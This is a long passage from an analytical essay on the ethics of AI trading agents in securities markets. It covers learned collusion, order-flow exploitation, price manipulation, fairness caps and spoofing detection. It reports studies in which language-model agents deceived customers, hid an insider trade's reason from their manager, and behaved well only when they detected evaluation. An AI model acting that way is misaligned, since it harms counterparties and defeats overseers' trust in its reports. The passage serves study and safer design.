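Cooper and colleagues say the debate over fast trading treats algorithms as "implicit moral agents", meaning that people judge what an algorithm does as an act of those who designed it, started it or oversee it. On this view, a trade that would be wrong for a human dealer is also wrong for software, and those people are responsible for it. That seems right about responsibility, but what a dealer owes also depends on facts that software changes, such as how many people are affected, whether they can go elsewhere and how much a warning would cost.

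At Citadel Securities' 2017 volume of 1.7 billion shares a day, an extra nine-tenths of a cent a share would come to about $15 million daily. Angel and McCabe cite a principle that nobody should make a relatively large gain by imposing a relatively small loss on someone else, and the pricing rule would violate it if all the trades are counted together. One could object to counting them together, since a buyer who loses 90 cents on 100 shares is no worse off when millions of others lose the same amount. Either way, nobody loses enough to complain, change brokers or sue, so the firm doesn't face the usual pressures on a dishonest shopkeeper and has more reason to check its own rule.

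Mistakes grow in the same way. In 2012 faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Michael Wellman*. Knight bore that loss itself, but an agent that misprices customers' trades could do them as much damage before anyone noticed. Angel and McCabe hold that speed is morally neutral and that only how a trader uses it matters. Mildenberger (2022) disagrees in *What (if anything) is wrong with high-frequency trading?*, because some harms, such as those of a flash crash, can't happen without speed. A firm that chooses to act faster than people can intervene should take more care beforehand.

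A customer who dislikes one dealer's price can ask another, but this helps less if the dealers use the same AI model, because they are less likely than human dealers to make different mistakes. Suppose each of five dealers has a one-in-five chance of overpricing an unusual bond. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five overprice it is 1 in 3,125. If all five use the same model and it makes the same error for each, the chance is still one in five. Real firms would give the model different data and instructions, so the chance would be somewhere in between. A firm that relies on competition to keep its prices fair should therefore know whether its competitors use the same model.

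**Inferring a weakness.** One of the seven dimensions of fairness that Angel and McCabe apply is freedom from impulse, or protection from one's own irrational urges. They dismiss it quickly because high-frequency traders are not taking advantage of drunks or others who can't control themselves. That was reasonable in 2012, but an agent that talks to customers and remembers their orders might work out who trades late at night after a loss, or who accepts the first price offered. Suppose the Lyon dealer's agent sells its bond for €10,060 to customers who usually compare prices and €10,150 to those who don't. Serving the second group costs no more, so those customers pay the extra €90 only because they don't compare prices.

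The bond buyer has no idea that the agent has drawn any conclusion about them, whereas a tourist being sized up by a market trader can look back at the seller and walk to the next stall. This difference matters even if the agent is only doing what market traders have always done, with more skill. The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele separates deep secrets, which the other side doesn't suspect, from shallow ones, which it could ask about. As *Uncovering the Secrets of the Common Law* summarizes her theory, people who did not know which side they would be on would want courts to require disclosure of deep secrets, but of shallow ones only when the two sides had unequal chances of finding out. Most retail traders know that professionals are better informed about shares, but few suspect that a dealer's agent has estimated how careless they are.

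An agent could disclose its estimate of how a person will behave, but an agent that told customers "we charge you more because you don't check" would soon lose them to competitors. The more realistic rule is that agents should not use such estimates to set prices. They may still use the same information to help people. For example, someone who seems to be chasing losses might benefit from a pause before the next trade.

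Marshall worried that a duty to share information would have no clear limits, and a human dealer could not have explained every trade to every customer. Software can explain much more at almost no cost. It still need not reveal its firm's forecasts, since the firm would then have less reason to make any. But some mistakes concern the customer's own order, not the value of the investment. For example, a customer might type 1,000 shares after discussing 100, or think an option is a share. If the dealer's agent recognizes such a mistake, correcting it takes away nothing the firm earned, because the firm's advantage did not come from better research.

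## How agents learn to take advantage without being told

The grain merchant at Rhodes decided to say nothing about the other ships. A firm that trains an agent to make money may never face such a decision. The agent tries many ways to quote and trade and repeats the profitable ones, and some of those profits come at the expense of people who know less.

Most of the evidence comes from simulated markets, because public data don't show which real traders use software that learns. The Dutch financial markets regulator (AFM) reports in *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) that machine learning is already widespread in algorithmic trading, but trading by fully autonomous AI agents is not.

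### Market makers that stop undercutting each other

Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, put two learning agents into a market like the Glosten-Milgrom model. Each customer asks both agents for a price and buys one share at the lower price if the share is worth more than that to him or her. The agents start out knowing nothing about the customers or the share. They use Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning in which an agent keeps an estimate of the profit from each price it could quote. After each customer, it updates the estimate for the price it has just tried:

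new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × profit from this customer

The learning rate, α, sets how much the latest result changes the estimate for a price. The agent either quotes the price with the highest estimate or picks one at random, in case another price is better. It picks at random less often as training goes on.

After a million customers, the two agents had usually settled on the same price, which was above the competitive price. HEC Paris' *AI Trading Algorithms Can Make Markets Less Competitive* (2026), the researchers' own summary, reports quotes that were sometimes almost twice the competitive price. Colliard and colleagues designed the market so that the agents could not collude. They attribute the high prices to the large variation in profits from customer to customer, which makes it hard for an agent to discover that a lower price would earn more.

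Suppose both agents charge 20 cents more than the share is worth on average, and each gets half the customers. An agent that tries 19 cents instead wins every customer. But the share's value then turns out to be $1 higher or lower than average, so a single sale brings either a profit of $1.19 or a loss of 81 cents. The agent needs many tries to see past this luck:

| Markup both agents charge | Average profit per customer | Average profit after undercutting by a cent | Gain | Tries until luck typically shifts the average by no more than the gain |
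|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 10 cents | 19 cents | 9 cents | about 120 |
| 4 cents | 2 cents | 3 cents | 1 cent | 10,000 |

Prices fall quickly at first and then stall, because by the time the markup is small, the agents experiment too rarely to learn that cutting it further would raise their profits.

The markup over the competitive price was larger when no customer was better informed, because profits then varied more. Wholesalers value retail orders for being uninformed, so learning agents may also overcharge most on those orders. Customers still paid less in total in markets without informed traders than in markets with them.

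The agents also raised prices when their losses to informed traders increased, but did not lower them when those losses decreased. After training, they stopped experimenting with other prices but kept updating their profit estimate for the price they had settled on. When losses increased, that estimate fell below the one for a higher price, so the agents switched. When losses decreased, the estimate rose, so they kept the old price.

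Adding more agents brought prices closer to the competitive level. Smaller price steps sometimes made prices less competitive, because each agent had more prices to test and tested each one less often. More experimentation would help customers, but Colliard and colleagues found that a firm has little reason to increase it. The firm's agent would undercut its rival for a while, the rival's agent would cut its price in response, and both firms would earn less. If a firm understands this and leaves the settings unchanged, its agent's high prices are hardly accidental.

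The size of the markup does not predict markups in real markets, where a firm would start with what it already knows about its customers rather than from nothing.

### Agents that learn to hold back

Collusion can also arise without an agreement. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated agents that have private information about an asset and decide how heavily to trade on it. If they all trade heavily, the price soon reflects what they know and their profits shrink. The agents learned to hold back and earned more than they would have by competing, although they never communicated.

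Goldstein's *AI Trading in Financial Markets* describes two ways that trading agents learned to collude. When there was little random trading in the market, the agents learned to punish each other for trading too heavily. If one agent's trades pushed the price past a threshold, the others began to trade heavily too, and everyone's profits fell. When there was a lot of random trading, the agents gave up on heavy trading after some unlucky results and did not try it enough to learn that it was profitable. The paper calls this "artificial stupidity". At moderate levels of random trading, the agents did not collude. When they did collude, the market became less liquid and prices became less informative.

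A follow-up study by the same researchers used agents that could plan ahead. When the asset's value rose, the agents together pushed its price up too far and then sold their holdings, at the expense of traders who follow price trends. Retail traders who buy a share because its price is rising would be among those who lose money.

Goldstein considers these results a credible guide to real markets because an algorithm, unlike a person in a laboratory, doesn't know that it is in an experiment. That is a good point about the algorithms, but the market in the experiments is much simpler than a real one. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) reports on a study of dealers in which such behavior seemed to require agents that used the same algorithm and started learning at the same time. It also developed so slowly that the researchers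 thought it exceedingly unlikely in financial markets. In the experiments by Colliard and colleagues, however, slow learning isn't reassuring, because those agents are slow to learn to compete.

### Profiting from someone else's large order

A market maker can profit more directly if it knows what another trader is about to do. *When AI Trading Agents Compete* (Jafree, Jain and Firoozye, 2025) trains an agent in this position. The other trader is an institution with an order too large for the market to absorb at once, so it splits the order into equal pieces and trades them at regular intervals. Steady buying pushes the price up, and steady selling pushes it down.

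The researchers used a simulated order book in which each order makes further orders more likely, so prices respond to what the agents do. The market-making agent could post and cancel orders at the best prices. It also received a number that was 1 while the institution was buying, −1 while the institution was selling and 0 otherwise. The agent had to learn for itself how to use this number.

The agent's obvious strategy is to hold shares while the institution buys and to be short (to have sold more shares than it owns) while the institution sells. After 140 rounds of training, the agent's median holding was 6 shares when the institution was buying, 4 when it was selling and 0 when it was absent. The agent had learned the buying half of the strategy but still held shares when the institution's selling pushed the price down.

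Its results match this. The table uses the Sharpe ratio, which is average profit divided by how much the profit varies. The ratio's level in a simulation means little, but the change in it is informative. The institution's cost is how much worse its price was than the midpoint when it started trading.

| | Institution buying | Institution selling |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's Sharpe ratio before the large order | 39.6 | 38.2 |
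| Agent's Sharpe ratio during the large order | 150.4 | −5.0 |
| Institution's cost per $1 million without the agent | $705 | $1,036 |
| Institution's cost per $1 million with the agent | $24 | $231 |

The agent did far better while the institution was buying, yet the institution paid less than it would have without the agent. Jafree and colleagues conclude that the agent can gain without making the other side's trading much more expensive. The agent may have earned its profit by providing liquidity more efficiently.

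This is less reassuring than it seems, because the comparison is with a market that didn't contain the agent. Almost any extra market maker might have reduced the institution's costs. Measuring the harm done by the extra information would require a comparison with an otherwise identical agent that lacked it. The researchers tested an uninformed agent against both a large and a small order, but they measured the institution's costs only for the small one, of 8 shares. The learning was also fragile. After 246 rounds, the agent's median holding was 2 shares whether the institution was buying or selling, so the researchers tested an earlier version of the agent.

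If the agent's profit did not come from the institution, it came from other traders, some of whom presumably sold shares to the agent before the price had finished rising. In a real market, a few of those sellers could be retail traders, who would not know that a large order was under way.

AFM calls this kind of trading order-flow exploitation and treats it as one of the main risks of using AI to execute trades. It is concerned that an adaptive algorithm could recognize the signs of a large order, buy first and make the institution placing it pay more. Unlike traditional front-running, this needs only pattern recognition, not inside information, and software could do it more consistently than people. AFM describes this as a possibility and calls for more discussion, but does not measure how often it happens now.

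The direct victims would be large investors such as pension funds, because a retail order for 100 shares leaves too little trace to be worth detecting. But the AFM expects large investors to respond by moving their orders to dark pools and private deals, which could reduce trading on the exchanges. Retail traders would then suffer too, since the exchanges' quotes are the benchmark for their prices.

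### When AI outperforms human traders

The agent in that experiment profited because someone told it about the order. *The Limits of AI Trading* (Dou, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026, presented in July) examines how well an agent would do against people without such help. In its mathematical model, AI traders learn only from prices and are each too small to move the market. Every human trader also has a private clue about what the asset is worth. Sophisticated humans estimate its value from both the clue and the price, while the least sophisticated use only the clue.

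The most sophisticated humans always earn more than the AI traders. Even the least sophisticated do so if random trading is heavy enough to make prices hard to learn from. The condition is

σ_z > ψσ_v / 2γ

where σ_z measures random trading, σ_v is the standard deviation of the asset's value, ψ is the amount of human traders and γ is a cost of trading. With the values in the researchers' illustrations (ψ = 0.6, σ_v = 1 and γ = 1), the threshold is 0.3.

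The AI traders can beat the least sophisticated humans when random trading is light (below 0.15 with the same values), but only if the humans' clues are of medium quality. Humans with very good clues know more than the price reveals, and when the clues are very poor, the price contains too little information for the AI to learn anything. The AI traders also all learn the same strategy, so their profits shrink toward zero as their number grows.

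These results are more encouraging for an analyst who researches companies than for most retail traders, because every human trader in the model has real private information. A person who buys because of a headline that everyone has read has none, and is more like the model's random traders, who provide the others' profits. The results also suggest that an agent's advantage over people in real markets comes less from learning than from things the model leaves out, such as speed, knowledge of other people's orders and the power to move prices.

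### Manipulation that nobody planned

*How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation* (Rauterberg, 2025) describes a simulation in which a trading agent could move prices. Rauterberg and his colleagues, including Michael Barr, Megan Shearer and Michael Wellman, let the agent trade in a simulated order book while it held a contract whose value depended on the average trade price in that market, weighted by trade size. The agent's only goal was profit.

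Suppose such a contract gains $10,000 for every cent that the average price rises. The agent buys enough shares to raise the average by 5 cents, and it loses $20,000 on those shares when the price falls back. The contract gains $50,000, so the agent is $30,000 ahead. The agents in the experiments learned to trade this way under two different training methods. In separate simulations by the computer scientist David Byrd, a profit-seeking agent discovered spoofing in a similar way.

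The other traders in the simulated market gained from the manipulation because the agent traded with them at a loss, so they would have had no reason to report it. The losers were outsiders whose payouts depended on the average price, much like the people on Polymarket who bet on Bitcoin's price over five minutes and lost because someone pushed the price in the last ten seconds.

A person who planned such trades could be guilty of manipulation. But US law generally requires proof of intent as well as a manipulative act, and here the firm only told the agent to make a profit. Its engineers may not know how the agent makes money, and the agent has no intent that a court would recognize. This gap in the law was still open in June 2026, when, according to Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026), the lawyer Joe Hall described the doctrine of manipulation as "built around an actor whose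 intent is to mislead the market". Goldstein sees the same problem with collusion, where regulators look for evidence of communication or intent.

The gap matters most when an agent trades with strangers on an exchange. It matters less for a firm's own customers, because the firm owes them fair pricing and best execution and can violate those duties even if it didn't mean to.

A firm's training method is one clue to whether it should have expected that its agent might learn to manipulate the market. As *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (2020) explains, an agent that learns only from historical prices can't discover manipulation, because those prices stay the same whatever it does. It can discover manipulation only in a live market or in a simulation whose prices respond to its orders. A firm that trains its agent in either setting has reason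 to check what the agent has learned, even if the firm never wanted it to manipulate prices.

Senator Mark Warner's Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, a bill introduced in December 2023, was based on a similar idea. It would have made anyone who deployed an AI system liable for its violations of securities law, whatever they intended, unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. Rauterberg points out that this would in effect replace the intent requirement with a negligence standard. That seems fair to firms, which could defend themselves by showing that they had tested the agent properly. It would also remove a bad incentive in current law, under which a firm may be safer if it doesn't look too closely at how its agent makes money.

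The AFM notes that, under existing EU rules on algorithmic trading, algorithms should not behave in unintended ways. A firm covered by these rules comes close to admitting a breach if it says it did not intend its agent's behavior.

Even a perfect law against manipulation would not cover the market makers that Colliard and colleagues studied, because those agents quoted high prices without misleading anyone.

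### Language models under pressure to sell

A language model trained on a lot of writing about honesty might seem less likely to cheat than an agent that has learned only from profit. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in simulated markets for expert services, where customers can't judge what they need. They count financial services among the real examples of such markets.

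In each market, four copies of the model play experts and four play customers. A customer has either a small or a big problem, with equal odds, and only the expert can tell which. Solving the problem is worth $10 to the customer. The full treatment costs the expert $6 and always works, while the cheap one costs $2 and solves only small problems. When Erlei and Meub gave the experts no particular objective, they set average prices of about $5 for the cheap treatment and $8 for the full one. At those prices, the possible results are:

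| Problem | What the expert does | Customer's result | Expert's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Cheap treatment, charges $5 | +$5 | $3 |
| Small | Cheap treatment, charges $8 | +$2 | $6 |
| Big | Full treatment, charges $8 | +$2 | $2 |
| Big | Cheap treatment, charges $8 | −$8 | $6 |

When experts met a customer only once and no rules prohibited cheating, they always intended to give the cheap treatment and charge for the full one. A customer would have lost $3 on average, and the customers stayed away. Adding one sentence to the prompt, "You only care about fairness between yourself and Player B", nearly eliminated the cheating. Experts whose objective was to maximize both sides' total payoff were also honest, but they set their prices so low that they lost money.

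The experiment shows that a firm can't assume its agent will be honest when nobody has asked for honesty. It does not show that GPT-5.1 would cheat a real saver. The instructions described a game between "Player A" and "Player B" and called for a strategy, which the model could have read as permission to cheat.

Rewards can make a model less honest even when its instructions require honesty. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimized language models to win over simulated audiences. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing rose by 14.0%, although the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. The models were not selling investments, but a broker that rewarded a chat agent for the number of trades its customers made would create a similar incentive.

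Rewards can change how agents behave without changing the model itself. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a study by Ying and colleagues in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after reflecting on the results. The agents began to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so. In the experiment that *LLM Evolution* itself reports, some agents drifted toward shorter and less accurate work, although nobody had told them how their pay was set or given them feedback.

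Competition should lower prices, but it may also make deception worse. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) tested language-model sellers under three kinds of financial pressure: higher platform fees, debt and a price war. Adding a guarantee scheme to the sellers' reputations generally reduced deception, but in the price war deception rose to about the level seen with reputations alone. When margins are thin, honesty costs a seller a larger share of its profit. Market makers in heavily traded shares also have thin margins, but they have less opportunity to lie because they mostly send prices rather than sales pitches.

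In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 would break trading rules under pressure. They had it manage a simulated portfolio for a struggling firm and gave it a tip about a secret merger. The model often traded on the tip and then hid the reason from its manager. Models have changed a great deal since then, but AFM still warns that language models under pressure can omit relevant details and rationalize questionable actions while appearing compliant. It adds that models may behave well in some tests because they detect that they are being evaluated. Passing a well-known insider-trading test is therefore weak evidence of how a model would behave with a real account.

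A language model can also affect prices without trading. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) examines an agent that trades in a simulated market and writes social media posts, so it could learn the old trick of talking up a share before selling it.

### When the customer has an agent too

A personal agent could protect its owner from some of this, since it can compare prices tirelessly and doesn't panic. How much it helps may depend on how good it is compared with the other side's agent.

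Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real belongings. In December 2025, the company gave 69 employees a budget of $100 each and had its Claude models buy and sell for them in an office marketplace. The employees described what they wanted in a short interview and then could not intervene. In the main run, whose trades people actually carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

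Everyone in the main run had the same model, Claude Opus 4.5. Three more runs were only for the study, and in two of them each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic compared the prices of 161 items that sold at least twice across the four runs. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20, so these differences are large. In one case, the same buyer got the same broken bicycle for $38 when Haiku was selling and for $65 when Opus was.

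The employees hardly noticed the difference between the models, rating Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices, so a customer probably can't make up for a weaker model with tougher instructions.

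Anthropic does not report that Opus deceived anyone, and the participants were colleagues in a friendly market. But if people can't tell whether they got a good deal on a bicycle, they are unlikely to be able to tell with a bond. A broker that supplies its customers' agents could save money by using a cheaper model, and few customers would find out how much they lost as a result.

An agent can also look for the wrong things. The customers in Erlei and Meub's markets were language models too, and they paid attention to the price rather than the expert's incentives. When the same group met for 16 rounds, prices fell and nearly all the customers began to buy, although most of the experts without a fairness instruction kept cheating. In one version, where the experts' only objective was their own profit and customers could recognize who had cheated them, the four customers together earned $55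 on average, compared with the $102 they would have earned by never buying anything. A retail trader's agent could make a similar mistake by choosing the dealer with the lowest commission and ignoring the markup hidden in the price.

Protections that work for people may also fail for their agents. In experiments with human customers, it helps if they can verify which treatment they received, because experts then can't charge for work they didn't do. With language models on both sides, verification often made no difference or left the market worse off.

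Agents that run on the same model share its weaknesses, too. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, gave simulated traders news about companies and varied only how the news was written. When they added one favorable and one unfavorable opinion to the same facts, buy orders fell by more than half. In another test, among agents running on the Mistral model, a more explanatory account of the same layoffs raised the share that traded from 14.0% to 74.7%. The models were small and much weaker than those brokers now offer, so the effects may be smaller today. If they persist, a dealer that knows which model its customers use could predict how thousands of them will react to an announcement, and a company could word the announcement to get the reaction it wants.

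## Writing the duties as rules and training agents to keep them

An agent trained only to make a profit may learn to overcharge customers or manipulate prices. A firm that wants different behavior has to describe it precisely enough to train for it. The companies that build language models have begun to do this by publishing rules on how their models should treat people they do not act for.

### What AI developers ask of their models

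*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, distinguishes Claude's principals, on whose behalf it acts, from other people in a conversation, whose interests still count. When Claude negotiates for someone, it should be truthful with the other side and treat them considerately, but it does not bargain on their behalf. Under this standard, an agent could not lie to its counterparty but could still bargain hard. In Anthropic's Project Deal, the stronger model got better prices without any reported deception.

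A customer who chats with a dealer's Claude agent may have a stronger claim. Under the constitution, Claude's principals include both the company that deploys it (the operator) and the person who writes to it (the user). The saver in Lyon who overpaid for a bond would apparently be a user. Claude should then consider her wellbeing as well as the dealer's instructions.

Claude should generally follow an operator's instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, but should give the operator less benefit of the doubt the more harm the instruction could do. Askell and colleagues give the example of an airline that tells Claude not to discuss the weather. Claude should comply, and tell customers who ask that it can't discuss the subject. A dealer could probably also tell Claude not to discuss other dealers' prices, as long as Claude told customers who asked that it couldn't.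 An instruction to charge people more when they seem confused would be much harder to defend.

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) is a similar document with a more explicit rule on deception: "By default, the assistant should not mislead the user, developer, or third parties". The rule covers false statements and deliberate omissions, but OpenAI defines an omission by its effect on "the user's understanding of the truth", so it is unclear how much a model must volunteer to anyone else.

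The rule is also only a default, which explicit instructions can override. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company tells its chatbot to hide which model it runs on, and when a customer asks, the correct reply is that the bot isn't sure. OpenAI adds that misleading people in this way may still violate its usage policies. Some higher rules, which no instruction can override, require models to avoid breaking the law. Lying to sell a security is usually illegal, so those rules should stop a dealer's agent from doing it if the model recognizes that the lie is illegal.

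OpenAI also allows a false answer as a last resort to protect information that someone has explicitly marked as confidential. A dealer's agent should not have that permission. If a customer asks whether the firm has seen a better price and the answer is confidential, the agent should refuse to answer, even if the refusal reveals something.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec in December 2025, mainly to add principles for teenage users, and again in August 2026. The August revision also addressed false premises and how models describe their own limits. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no change on third parties or negotiation in either revision. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) still described truthfulness as a default that only explicit instructions can override.

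Writing a rule does not guarantee that a model follows it. Anthropic has Claude produce training material from the constitution, including sample conversations and rankings of possible responses, but warns that Claude may not always live up to the document. OpenAI points out that a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that measure how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec.

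Anthropic generally prefers teaching good judgment to imposing strict rules. Askell and colleagues think clear rules make most sense when errors are very costly, when judgment may not be reliable enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. Quoting prices to the public fits the last two cases. In El and Zou's experiments, rewarding models for sales made them more deceptive even when they were told to be truthful, and customers will test an agent that seems willing to make exceptions. A market maker trained by reinforcement learning also works only with numbers, so telling it to be considerate has no effect.

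But rules can teach a language model the wrong lesson. Askell and colleagues worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help might learn that it should protect itself before the person. A broker's chat agent that had to recite risk warnings in every conversation could likewise learn to protect the broker before the customer. Such an agent needs to learn the reasons for its rules as well as the rules.

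### Four conditions that software can test

Researchers tried writing moral rules for trading agents before language models could trade. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, in *Multi-Agent Based Ethical Asset Management*, built simulated agents that choose among actions that are possible, desirable and moral. One of their sample rules is "Transparency is good". Another makes it immoral to sell more of an asset than buyers are bidding for between the current price and 5% below its moving average. Software can check the second rule against the order book, but someone has to decide what transparency requires before software can check the first.

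The duties from law and ethics need the same treatment. Four of them could become these conditions:

| Duty | Condition | What the software compares |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | The agent says nothing false or misleading | Each message with the data the agent had when it sent it |
| Respect for customers' orders | The agent does not trade for its firm ahead of a customer's order | The times and prices of the firm's trades and the customer's |
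| No exploitation | A person never gets a worse price for seeming confused or captive | The quote with and without the signs of confusion or captivity |
| Fair pricing | If the person relies on the quote, the markup over the agent's own best estimate of value stays below a cap | The quote with the estimate at the time of the trade |

**Honesty.** A false statement such as "nobody is offering a better price" is fairly easy to catch if the agent's data include a better price. Misleading silence is harder to catch, but one useful test is whether the agent's refusal to answer depends on what the answer is. OpenAI applies this test to confidential instructions, so a model may refuse to confirm that they contain a certain word if it would also have refused had the word been absent. A chat agent that always declines to discuss news would also pass.

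**Trading ahead.** FINRA's rule against trading ahead of a customer is precise enough to program. An agent could still learn to break it, without anyone intending this, if it finds that customers' orders predict prices and trades on that pattern. The safest design keeps customers' pending orders out of the data the firm's own trading agent receives. If one agent must both handle customers' orders and trade for the firm, the firm can run it again on the same market data with the customer's order removed. If the agent makes a purchase only when the order is present, the firm needs to explain why, for example that the agent was buying the shares to pass on to the customer.

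**Fair pricing.** The cap uses the agent's own estimate because a public price can be out of date. In the FastFill example, Citadel Securities' algorithm sold shares at $10.009 while a direct feed showed them on offer at $10.00. With a cap of half a cent, the sale would pass if the firm measured its markup from the public price of $10.01, but fail if it measured from the $10.00 offer.

The firm's estimate could become inflated, however, if a higher estimate let the agent charge more. To prevent this, the firm can train the estimate separately, reward it only for accuracy, and use the same number to value its own holdings. When there is also a reliable market price, the cap should start from the estimate or the market price, whichever is better for the customer. The estimate can leave out the firm's long-range forecasts, which the firm doesn't have to share, but it can't leave out a price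 the firm can already see.

### Letting identity lower a price but not raise it

Hiding all information about customers from an agent would stop it from exploiting them, but would often hurt retail traders, because their orders are cheaper to fill. Suppose a dealer's costs are 0.2 cents a share for retail customers and 2.2 cents for better informed professionals. Each group sends half the orders, all the same size, and competition keeps the dealer's profit at zero. If the dealer couldn't tell the groups apart, it would charge everyone 1.2 cents a share, a cent more than retail orders cost to fill.

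| What the agent does | Retail markup | Professional markup |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores who is asking | 1.2 cents | 1.2 cents |
| Charges each group what it costs to serve | 0.2 cents | 2.2 cents |

If the agent ignores who is asking, a retail customer pays an extra $1 on 100 shares, and a professional saves the same amount.

A one-sided rule avoids this by letting the agent use what it knows about a retail customer only to improve on the quote it would give a stranger, which here is a markup of 1.2 cents. The software can calculate each price twice, once with the customer's data and once with those fields blank, and use whichever is better for the customer. The rule would protect only individuals, so the dealer could still charge professionals 2.2 cents. Competition would still be needed to make the dealer pass the full saving on to retail customers.

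A dealer could evade the one-sided rule by raising its standard price. The dealer in Lyon could call €10,150 its standard price and give a €90 "discount" to people who usually compare prices, and everyone else would still overpay. The rule therefore works only with a cap on the standard markup.

Blanking out fields may not be enough either, because the time of night, the size of the order or the broker it came from can reveal much of what the firm has removed. A language model can also recognize a counterparty's confusion from the conversation. The firm can deal with that by having a separate program set the price without seeing the chat. The chat agent would then only relay that price.

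### What a cap on the markup costs

Suppose an agent adds a markup of h cents a share to its costs, and a customer accepts with probability 1 − h/10. At 2 cents, 80% of customers accept, and at 10 cents nobody does. The average profit per request, for one share, is

h × (1 − h/10)

This is highest at a markup of 5 cents, which half the customers accept, so the agent earns 2.5 cents per request.

Captive customers, who can't easily reach another dealer, accept with probability 1 − h/40. The best markup for them is 20 cents. Half of them again accept, so the agent earns an average of 10 cents per request. If the agent can recognize captive customers, it will learn to charge them four times the markup it charges the others, although they cost no more to serve.

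Hiding from the agent which customers are captive can make things worse. Suppose half of all requests come from captive customers. The best markup below 10 cents is then 8 cents, which earns an average of 4 cents per request. A markup of 20 cents earns an average of 5 cents, so the agent would charge everyone 20 cents and lose all the customers who aren't captive.

With a cap of 5 cents, 87.5% of captive customers accept, and the agent earns 5 × 0.875 = 4.375 cents per request, which is 5.625 cents less than at 20 cents. If customers accept whenever a trade is worth the markup to them, captive customers gain about 10.3 cents per request from the cap, because they pay less and more of them trade. The gain is less clear when customers accept because they are confused.

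Finding the most profitable behavior within such a limit is a problem of constrained optimization. The standard approach puts a price on exceeding the limit, called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ. For captive customers, the agent then maximizes

h × (1 − h/40) − λ × (h − 5)

An extra cent of markup now changes the result by 1 − h/20 − λ. Setting this to zero gives the best markup, h = 20 × (1 − λ):

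| λ | Markup the agent chooses | Profit per request, before the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 cents | 10 cents |
| 0.25 | 15 cents | 9.375 cents |
| 0.50 | 10 cents | 7.5 cents |
| 0.75 | 5 cents | 4.375 cents |

When the multiplier λ is 0.75, the agent chooses the 5-cent markup without being forced to. The multiplier also measures the incentive to break the rule. At the cap, raising the markup by a cent would add about 0.75 cents to the profit per request.

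The developer does not need to know the right multiplier in advance. Training can start with λ at zero and update it after each batch of requests:

new λ = old λ + 0.01 × (average markup − 5)

The agent begins with a markup of 20 cents, which raises λ to 0.15 and brings the markup down to 17 cents. The next update raises λ to 0.27 and brings the markup down to 14.6 cents. λ eventually settles at 0.75 and the markup at 5 cents.

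This procedure limits only the average markup, which is not enough for a duty owed to each customer. Suppose half the customers are captive and the agent can tell which. The most profitable way to average 5 cents is to charge captive customers markups of 8 cents and the others 2 cents. The cap should therefore apply to every quote. The firm's software can enforce this without any training by reducing markups above 5 cents before it sends the quote. Training matters more for conduct that software can't check one order at a time.

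### Training an agent not to spoof

Spoofing is an example of such conduct. A spoofer who owns shares posts bids, waits for others to raise the price, then sells the shares and cancels the bids. Each step is ordinary, and the same steps in a different order can be innocent.

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) trained a program to recognize spoofing and used it to steer a trading agent away from spoofing. The simulated stock market had 1,000 slower traders, each with a private opinion of the share's value, and ten fast traders that predicted prices from the order book.

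Byrd first added a spoofer that followed handwritten rules and recorded what every trader did. This produced about 2.6 million sequences of 20 actions each, 3.2% of them from the spoofer. A neural network learned to score each sequence from 0 (innocent) to 1 (spoofing). Its only inputs were whether each action placed or canceled an order and whether the order was to buy or sell. In a test with about 17,000 spoofing sequences and 505,000 others, the network missed one spoofing sequence and wrongly flagged 36 innocent ones.

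Byrd then replaced the spoofer with an agent that used Q-learning, the same simple method used by the market makers that Colliard and colleagues studied. The agent received rewards for profit and a small penalty for each message it sent to the exchange. It could buy immediately, sell, post a bid below the market, move or cancel its bids, or do nothing. Nobody told it to spoof, but spoofing was the most profitable strategy it found. Another version, which could not post bids and wait, made a small profit without spoofing.

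**The guidance.** Byrd tried two ways of using the recognizer to guide the agent. One changed the reward for a profitable sale:

new reward = profit × (1 − recognizer's score)

A profit of $1,000 from a sequence that scored 0.9 would therefore count as only $100. The other method changed how the agent chose its next action. The agent normally chose each action with a probability proportional to e raised to the action's estimated value, so it picked higher-valued actions more often. Before each choice, the recognizer scored the sequence formed by adding each possible action to the agent's last 20, and Byrd multiplied that action's value by 1 minus the score. Suppose two actions have values of 2 and 1. The agent would normally choose the first 73% of the time. If the recognizer scores the first 0.9 and the second 0, the first action's value drops to 0.2 and the agent chooses it only 31% of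 the time.

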